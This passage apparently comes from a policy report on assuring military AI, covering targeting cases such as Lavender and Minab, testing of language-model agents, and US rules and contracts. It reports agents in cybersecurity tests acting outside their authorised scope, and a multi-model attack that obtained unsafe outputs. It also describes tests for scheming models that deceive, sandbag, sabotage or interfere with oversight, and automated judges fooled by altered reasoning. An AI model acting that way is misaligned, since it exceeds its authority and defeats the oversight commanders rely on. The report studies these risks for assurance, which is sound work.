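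That practice makes it hard to call the accidents automation bias in the ordinary sense. A crew taught to leave a machine in automatic mode is following its training when it does so. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. When standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them, and teaching operators about bias won't correct it.

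In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented the passengers' deaths.

### Measuring calibrated trust

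Users' trust is calibrated when they expect a system to be right about as often as it is. Since accuracy varies with conditions, trust should too. The classifier described earlier was right on 94% of desert images and 60% of snow images. An analyst who accepts 90% of its labels in both places trusts it about the right amount in the desert and far too much in the snow.

In the West Point experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of better calibration. Relying more on tested advisers is sensible, but the cadets gained nothing from it in the experiment because chance determined whether the advice was right. In service, the benefit would depend on the quality of the test reports behind the label.

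The Pentagon had recognised the need to measure trust by 2023, when GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* described its plans for a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Kim Sablon, the official responsible for trusted AI, said the center would address the balance of roles between people and machines. The plans did not specify a measure of trust or a target.

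A simple way to test human oversight is to plant known false targets among real ones during an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. If a team rejects 40 out of 50, its rejection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a team that rejects 40%. Testers should repeat this at different paces, including that of a real campaign with tired staff, and report the rate for each. A commander would then know roughly how much the rejection rate falls when the number of targets per hour doubles. Exercises are a better place for this test than operations because the planted targets must never be able to reach a weapon.

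### Lavender

Public evidence on how carefully people review targets in war is mostly testimony. The best-known case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, relying on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts.

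The IDF, Israel's army, denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians.

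Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, published in December 2024, Kahn and colleagues consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute Lavender's effects to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the main failure of oversight, if there was one, happened when that threshold was set, and timing the analysts would not reveal it.

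A directive that requires independent examination doesn't show that analysts carried one out, and six officers' accounts can't establish what the whole army did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the army's systems. It nonetheless argues that Israel's use of AI in the war was more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

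The reported figures can still show why what a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. If 90% accuracy means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 who were not. Even with an hour for each name, a reviewer who confirmed only that each target was male would remove the women among those 3,700 but none of the men.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not released its findings, and as of late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the targeting decision comes from officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.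 The Los Angeles Times carried their account.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images, which are independent of the officials' account, show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The officials said the American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

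American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours preparing such target lists, but for this attack they did much of the work in minutes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. The site was entered into Maven with its outdated label and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why it had not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

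If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says finding such faults was never its responsibility.

The accounts do not establish that an AI system chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point, and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. It is also unclear whether one of Maven's AI functions moved the site up the list or the software merely passed the record along. The officials have not said whether the staff who trusted Maven too much handled this target. The wrong label was years old and would also have misled people working from paper.

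AI probably had its greatest effect by speeding up targeting and reducing the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army corps using Maven matched with 20 people a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Much of the work saved must have been clerical work that people no longer need to do, but some of those 2,000 people might have recognised a playground in a photograph.

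The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team of specialists in reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed 167. The officials concede that such a review might not have caught the error. Reviewers would have had a good chance of catching it if they had checked recent satellite images, but the database entry alone would not have revealed it.

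UN investigators found in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Their report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*), and they assessed US conduct, not the performance of the software.

### Could more automated checking help?

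Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation may remedy such errors. Software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine, according to the story in NDTV. The new doctrine's drafters also expect AI to compare data from several platforms to corroborate what the forces have collected. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no count.

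The argument is strong for a case like Minab. There was evidence that the site was a school, some of it public, but nobody connected it to the target file. A computer can compare such evidence with the files for 1,000 targets in minutes, and it checks the last as thoroughly as the first.

In the earlier example, an automated check that removed 70% of the 495 civilian objects and no military ones would leave 149 civilian objects for the reviewer. Even if a hurried reviewer rejected only 40% of those, the final list would be 50% military, slightly better than the careful reviewer managed without the check. If the check led the reviewer to relax and reject only 10%, the list would still be 40% military, compared with 23% for a hurried reviewer without the check.

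The army can lose the gain from the check by processing more objects. With the check and a hurried reviewer, 89 civilian objects remain on the list. If commanders used the time saved to process four times as many objects, 356 would remain, more than the 297 that the hurried reviewer left without the check.

A check against public maps can also fail, because a school missing from the map produces no conflict and an enemy can create a false one by labelling a barracks as a clinic. The tool should therefore send conflicts to a person instead of removing targets automatically, which requires enough staff to examine them. The display should also distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not checked". Some of Central Command's staff apparently could not tell these apart, and a new tool that catches most errors will give users more reason to assume it catches all of them. Testers can measure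 this overreliance by planting outdated records in an exercise, including some the tool is known to miss, and counting how many the staff find on their own.

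## How are commercial language models and AI agents assured for military use?

Testers can measure how often a commercial language model completes a stated task, but each result applies only to that task, model version and set of test conditions. AI agents are harder to assure because small errors add up over many steps, and an agent that remembers earlier work keeps changing. In August 2026, researchers proposed a detailed method for testing agents in military headquarters, but they have not tried it. In the United States, a dispute over who may limit the use of these models has reached the courts.

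### A product with no fixed task

Military staff choose what to use a commercial language model for, whereas a tank detector is ordered for one job. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One officer may use a model to shorten a report, while another uses it to estimate how much fuel a brigade needs. A good score on summaries is almost no evidence about fuel estimates, so testers have to choose the tasks that matter most and tell users which ones they didn't test.

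A model can also give different answers to the same question. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite studies in which repeated runs varied substantially even at settings that users expect to remove randomness. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will usually pass if testers ask once, but has only an 11% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row.

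Vendors replace their models with new versions, and each new version needs regression tests. A buyer can freeze one version on its own network to keep the test results valid, but then it misses later fixes. Freezing the model isn't always enough, because a change to its standing instructions, its tools or the data it can search may also change what it does.

Companies often don't share a model's training data or its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo that sets rules for buying language models, advises agencies to avoid requirements that would force vendors to disclose weights, according to ExecutiveGov. Without the training data, testers can't check whether it included their questions, so they have to write new ones and keep them secret.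 They also can't search as thoroughly for harmful inputs without the weights.

### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent that drafts a supply plan might take 20 steps, such as looking up each unit's stocks, checking which roads are open and booking trucks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.818

Almost one plan in five therefore contains an error.

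| Steps | All succeed at 99% each | All succeed at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

Real errors depend on one another, because each output becomes the input to the next step. An agent that misreads a unit's fuel stocks at step 3 may calculate the wrong delivery at step 9 and book the wrong trucks at step 15. If testers divide all the errors they find by all the steps, they count that one mistake three times and underestimate the share of runs that are error-free. The average also hides how badly the runs with errors went. An agent may also correct some of its mistakes. If it caught half of them before they did harm, the success rate for 20 steps would rise to about 90%.

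Testers can avoid these problems by treating a whole run as one trial. Under the zero-failure rule, they need 299 runs in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails at less than 1% of such tasks. The 5,980 steps in those runs still count as only 299 trials. The trials are independent only if testers clear the agent's memory between runs, but an agent in service would normally keep it.

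### A method for agents in command and control

Command and control means directing forces by setting aims, tracking units and adjusting plans. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods can support such a promise.

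One study collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. It found eight assumptions, including that testers can specify the inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent, and that results stay valid until somebody declares a change. AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. For example, an agent chooses which databases to query, so part of its input doesn't exist until it runs. An agent that carries its own conclusions from one watch to the next may also behave differently after a month, even though nobody has changed the software and no rule requires a retest.

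The paper separates three levels. The model interprets information and chooses actions. The agent is the model with its memory, its tools and the software that runs it step by step. The deployed system is a group of agents with their operators and the organisation around them. Good results at one level may not carry over to the next. In one experiment Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

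The paper proposes ten narrow claims in place of one broad claim that a system is safe and effective, and it reviews the methods that might supply evidence for each.

| Level | What testers would measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Responses to selected inputs | Abilities and failures that appear only in service |
| Agent | Whether each step was correct and permitted, how much runs vary, and whether behaviour drifts as memory builds up | How large a change should trigger a new approval |
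| Deployed system | How errors spread between agents, and which failures appear only when agents work together | Whether operators can supervise it |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent that reassigns units proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers following a conventional plan might treat both as "unit reassignments" and sample only the harmless one. Under the paper's method, testers would first define the agent's role and write down which moves need a commander's permission. Separate software would check each proposed action against those rules and block any that broke them.

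Testers would then run the same task many times, with the model, tools and starting memory fixed, to measure normal variation. In service, they could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If the copy recommends holding back a reserve in 85 of 100 runs and the fielded agent does so in 60, the gap is too large to be chance, and the fielded agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. The change might still be sensible, but a change of plan based on fresh intelligence can look exactly like one that results from misreading the commander's aims, so somebody has to trace which information the agent used.

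Reading every step takes time. Another language model can do some of the reading, but these automated judges are unreliable. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use them to pick out runs for people to examine, not to certify a system. Their paper also cites July 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted outside their authorised scope. An acceptance test should therefore record every action and fail any run in which the agent exceeds its authority, even if it completes the task.

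The largest gap is human supervision, which the paper names as a condition for safe use but does not assess. Operators' approval rates rise when a system improves and also when operators stop checking its output, so a high rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Richard and colleagues ran no tests and inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. Many of the remedies come from recent papers whose methods nobody has tested in command and control. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. The advice to give test evidence an expiry date and a named owner still seems useful because it doesn't depend on the untested methods.

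### Testing for concealed aims

Most of these tests check for mistakes. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) recommend that American agencies also test for scheming, in which a model pursues aims its users did not intend and hides them. Both work at Apollo Research, which runs such tests and could gain from the recommendation.

One proposed approach starts from two principles in existing Pentagon guidance, reliability and governability. To assess reliability, agencies would test whether a model deceives its users, deliberately underperforms, sabotages work, takes access it was not given or interferes with oversight. To assess governability, the ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves, agencies would run the same tests and also attack their own safeguards, on the assumption that the model might not cooperate.

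Pistillo and Stix suggest that agencies first test a model in a closed environment, then repeat the tests under realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information, few permissions and little at stake. A model that showed worrying behaviour would go back to the closed environment. Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing, so that nobody could lower the standard afterwards. Prototype contracts would make these results a success measure, and only a company that met it would be awarded a production contract. The Pentagon signed prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025.

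Pistillo and Stix compare their tests to a background check because the tests can reveal warning signs but can't prove that a model will behave as intended. Much of the evidence for scheming comes from experiments in which researchers gave a model a harmful goal, though there are early signs of scheming in models that weren't given one. Pistillo and Stix accept that scheming in current models may not be an imminent danger. A clean result will also be weaker evidence if future models can tell when they are being tested. Testing the safeguards is the more robust half of the proposal because limits on an agent's access also reduce the harm from ordinary errors.

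### A common test tool

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to test any supplier's models the same way. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, describes a "harness", software that connects to a model, runs tests and reports the results. The project is called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

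The tool has to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. If analysts alone found 80% of the errors in a set of reports, a model alone found 90% and the two together found 85%, the analysts would be rejecting some of the model's correct findings, which a test of the model alone would not show. The tool must also audit agents safely, simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks on the models.

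Companies also had to propose ways of writing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The benchmarks should resist gaming and use openly available models as a baseline. A shared test harness would make suppliers' results comparable, and keeping tasks secret would make them harder to train for. But someone still has to decide which tasks represent the mission and what score is good enough. Proposals were due on 24 March.

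### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but in September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

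In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a general policy that its contracts would permit "any lawful use" of AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said it would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon releases artificial intelligence strategy* (2026)). Anthropic still refused to accept those terms. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

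Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10** covers defence purchases for national security systems. A federal court in California blocked this designation in late March, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports, and set it aside on 27 August. The law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not one. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
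- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** restricts what contractors may use in performing federal contracts. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that they generally have to report any banned product they find within three business days. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

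Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The designation under the supply chain act remains in force despite the California ruling (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). However, the White House's June memorandum, under which AI companies are expected to comply with Pentagon demands, allows a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Breaking Defense, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

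The Pentagon's case rests on commanders' dependence on their equipment. They have to know before a battle that it will work, and cannot negotiate with a supplier during one. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation overseas. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The law also limits what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace lawmakers but not a software company's managers.

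This case is weak in places because the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates.

Anthropic can answer that a manufacturer should disclose a product's known limits. Its head, Dario Amodei, objects to fully autonomous weapons on reliability grounds, and ordinary assurance restricts a system to uses supported by evidence. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, whereas a saboteur would hide them, and the Pentagon was free to buy from its competitors. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that under the ruling a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

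### Reliability and the right to decide

Testers could check Amodei's claim about reliability by measuring how often a particular weapon built on Claude attacked the wrong target under stated operating conditions. Neither ruling depended on such evidence. A low error rate would answer his objection for that weapon in those conditions. It would not settle whether a supplier may refuse, and it has no bearing on mass surveillance, which a model might carry out very reliably.

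*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, argues that "any lawful use" terms shift responsibility for managing risk to the government. Yet the strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that a new board can waive. Having the final say over how a model is used does not make the model reliable, so if the Pentagon wants that authority, it also needs the staff, access and time to test the model for those uses.

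A model that refuses a task the army requires has failed to perform. Testers can count such refusals by running the planned tasks in advance, but they cannot test a version that the vendor has not trained yet. A contract that fixed the approved version and required notice of any update would therefore address part of the court's concern without settling who was right about autonomous weapons.

### The contract templates of October 2026

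On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for buying language models. The templates implement an executive order requiring models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the budget office's memo on the same subject. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) lists three: a memorandum in which the buying office selects the information it needs, standard text specifying what vendors must submit, and contract clauses. Offices may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but they must comply with the White House rules.

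A vendor may have to supply documentation of the model, its acceptable use policy and a way for users to report outputs that seem to break the rules. For some uses, officials can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The requirements also apply to subcontractors, and the Pentagon can act against a vendor that fails to correct a violation.

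These documents may be more useful for assurance than the two principles, because a model could satisfy both principles and still plan a supply route badly. Records of training and earlier evaluations would help testers examine any property of a model, including how well it does military work. Truthfulness is partly testable, because the order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. Testers could ask questions that have no known answer and count how often the model invents one. Neutrality is harder to score, since people disagree about which answers are neutral.

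A reseller may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the guidance accepts that firms further from the developer will have less information to give. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports concerns that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller firms. The budget office's memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. The Vanguard USA points out that public accounts of the templates don't make clear how the Pentagon will treat those systems. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the Pentagon to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

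## What do United States rules require?

The Pentagon requires realistic testing of every autonomous weapon and, for many of them, two rounds of approval by senior officials. Its requirements for other military AI are looser, and many of the specific ones are in guidance that a programme office can easily miss. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but there was still no public sign of it by early December. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also shortened some approvals and cut the staff who oversee operational tests.

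### Five principles and six tenets

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: people exercise judgment and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- Equitable: developers take steps against unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the methods and data behind a system.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testers check it within them.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

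A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, such as real-time monitoring of systems in use. A responsible-AI strategy with 64 separate efforts followed in 2022.

The tenets still seem to apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, assessed the Pentagon against them in a report of 14 October 2026, and the Pentagon accepted both of its recommendations. But the tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the document containing them is "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The five principles have more force for weapons, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them.

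GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The ten were a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage. Even if they were a random sample, the share of all projects with unaligned requirements could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

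The staffing figures are more certain. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, so each person would have had to cover more than 100 projects. GAO also found 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts incomplete in April, according to The Vanguard USA. A council through which parts of the Pentagon share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

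The division belongs to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The Pentagon set up the office under a 2021 memo that gave its work a higher priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The office is now under the department's head of research and engineering, and office officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

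### Which weapons need senior review

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. The directive sets conditions that developers and commanders have to meet. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the revision, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and called the revision "not a major policy change," Breaking Defense reported.

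Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on who selects the target, what the target is and whether an operator supervises the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so it goes through ordinary approval. The directive also exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon, most of them defensive.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | No | It is semi-autonomous |
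| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, not people |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No | The 2023 version added this exemption |
| A jammer that picks which drones to jam | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
| A drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicles to attack | Yes | No exemption covers it |
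| A gun that guards a base by choosing which people to shoot | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |

Three officials must approve a weapon that needs senior review before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review can cover only designs and test plans, so test results can influence only the decision to field the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

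The directive's testing requirements also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also check that it breaks off or asks for input if it cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. These requirements are demanding, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so two programmes could both claim to meet them after very different amounts of testing.

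The directive does not cover decision support systems because they are not weapons. The drone-mounted detector described earlier would not need senior review if it only added trucks to a list for analysts, even if hurried analysts approved nearly everything on it.

The boundary between the categories is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. One difficulty is that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets instead of a single one. If an officer orders a drone to attack "the tanks in this valley", it is unclear whether the officer or the drone selects the targets. A developer who wants to avoid senior review has a reason to say that the officer selects them.

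### The update due in September

Trump ordered the update in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June 2026. The 90-day period ended on 3 September. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider aim of faster adoption. The Pentagon must review the directive every year after that.

The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs.

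No new version appears to have become public by early December, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a delay. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text that it has not released. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. Congress should know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to what the Pentagon requires.

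### What else NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, national security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (the four properties described earlier) and operates lawfully. They must also use rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum sets no numerical standards, so how strict these requirements are depends largely on the documents agencies must write under it.

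| Order | Who has to carry it out | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Plan for access to computing power, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and the budget office, with other agencies | 3 September |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
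| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The same two officials and the head of the National Security Agency | 3 October |
| Training in the use and limits of AI | Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

The September deadline applies only to the plan for the test range, and the range itself depends on money from Congress. A shared range could be very useful if it offered jammed radio links, hidden vehicles and a competent mock enemy, since few programmes can afford to stage all three alone. The standard test methods must also cover how agencies keep highly secure AI systems up to standard after fielding.

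Outsiders cannot easily check whether agencies met these deadlines, because an agency could meet them all without making any document public. Two White House officials review the test methods before publication, and agencies publish them only "where appropriate". A classified annex was also due on 3 September.

NSPM-11 also repealed the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices, including realistic testing, for uses with serious consequences. The repeal took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was not due for three months. The Pentagon's directives and test instructions continued to apply, so testing was still required. The replacement is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules also require agencies to test high-impact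 AI before use and monitor it afterwards.

Reactions to the memorandum differ partly because people compare it with different policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with Biden's memorandum and finds that the priority has shifted from governance to speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a similar complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead compares it with Trump's first AI order and his 2025 action plan, and finds it more cautious because it calls for rigorous testing and restricts surveillance. All of them can be right, because the memorandum demands more testing than Trump's earlier AI policies did but also removes safeguards that Biden had put in place.

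### A rule against changes by vendors

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, including for test and evaluation work. Klare links the memorandum's treatment of suppliers to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

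If vendors need approval before making modifications, testers have a chance to rerun their tests before a new version reaches users. This benefit of the restriction has little to do with that dispute.

However, the approving office needs enough staff to examine each change, or it will approve changes without reading them or hold up urgent security fixes. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so vendors and agencies may disagree about which changes need approval. It also lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", but a vendor that runs a model on its own computers can still switch it off, even if its contract forbids this. To prevent that, an agency would have to run a copy of the model on computers the agency controls.

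### What a programme office has to read

A manager who buys an AI system for the Pentagon follows several Defense Department instructions. The top instruction, 5000.02, sets up six routes for buying equipment. Most custom software follows the route in instruction 5000.87, which has a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, the team writes strategies for testing, cybersecurity, intellectual property and support after fielding. Instruction 5000.89 contains the department's general rules for test and evaluation.

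The most specific rules for AI are in the December 2024 manual on operational testing, discussed earlier. The manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the commercial language models the Pentagon has since made available to its staff. The methods ordered by NSPM-11 could fill that gap.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier, examined whether such documents specify what a programme office should do. It followed a hypothetical AI system through the planning phase. The system runs on computers near the front, where communications are unreliable, and combines camera, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a person. For comparison, the study also followed a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. It rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

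| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What the guidance leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing major, if the team also uses supplementary guidance |
| Data | Partial | Standards for where data come from, how well people label them and which version is in use |
| Cybersecurity | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Support after fielding | Partial | The drop in performance that should trigger retraining or a new approval |
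| Human oversight | Partial | A check that people can actually override the system |

The study gave testing its rating only because it counted guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which is more specific than the core instructions. A team that never finds this guidance may test a targeting model like ordinary software, checking that a few known inputs give the expected outputs.

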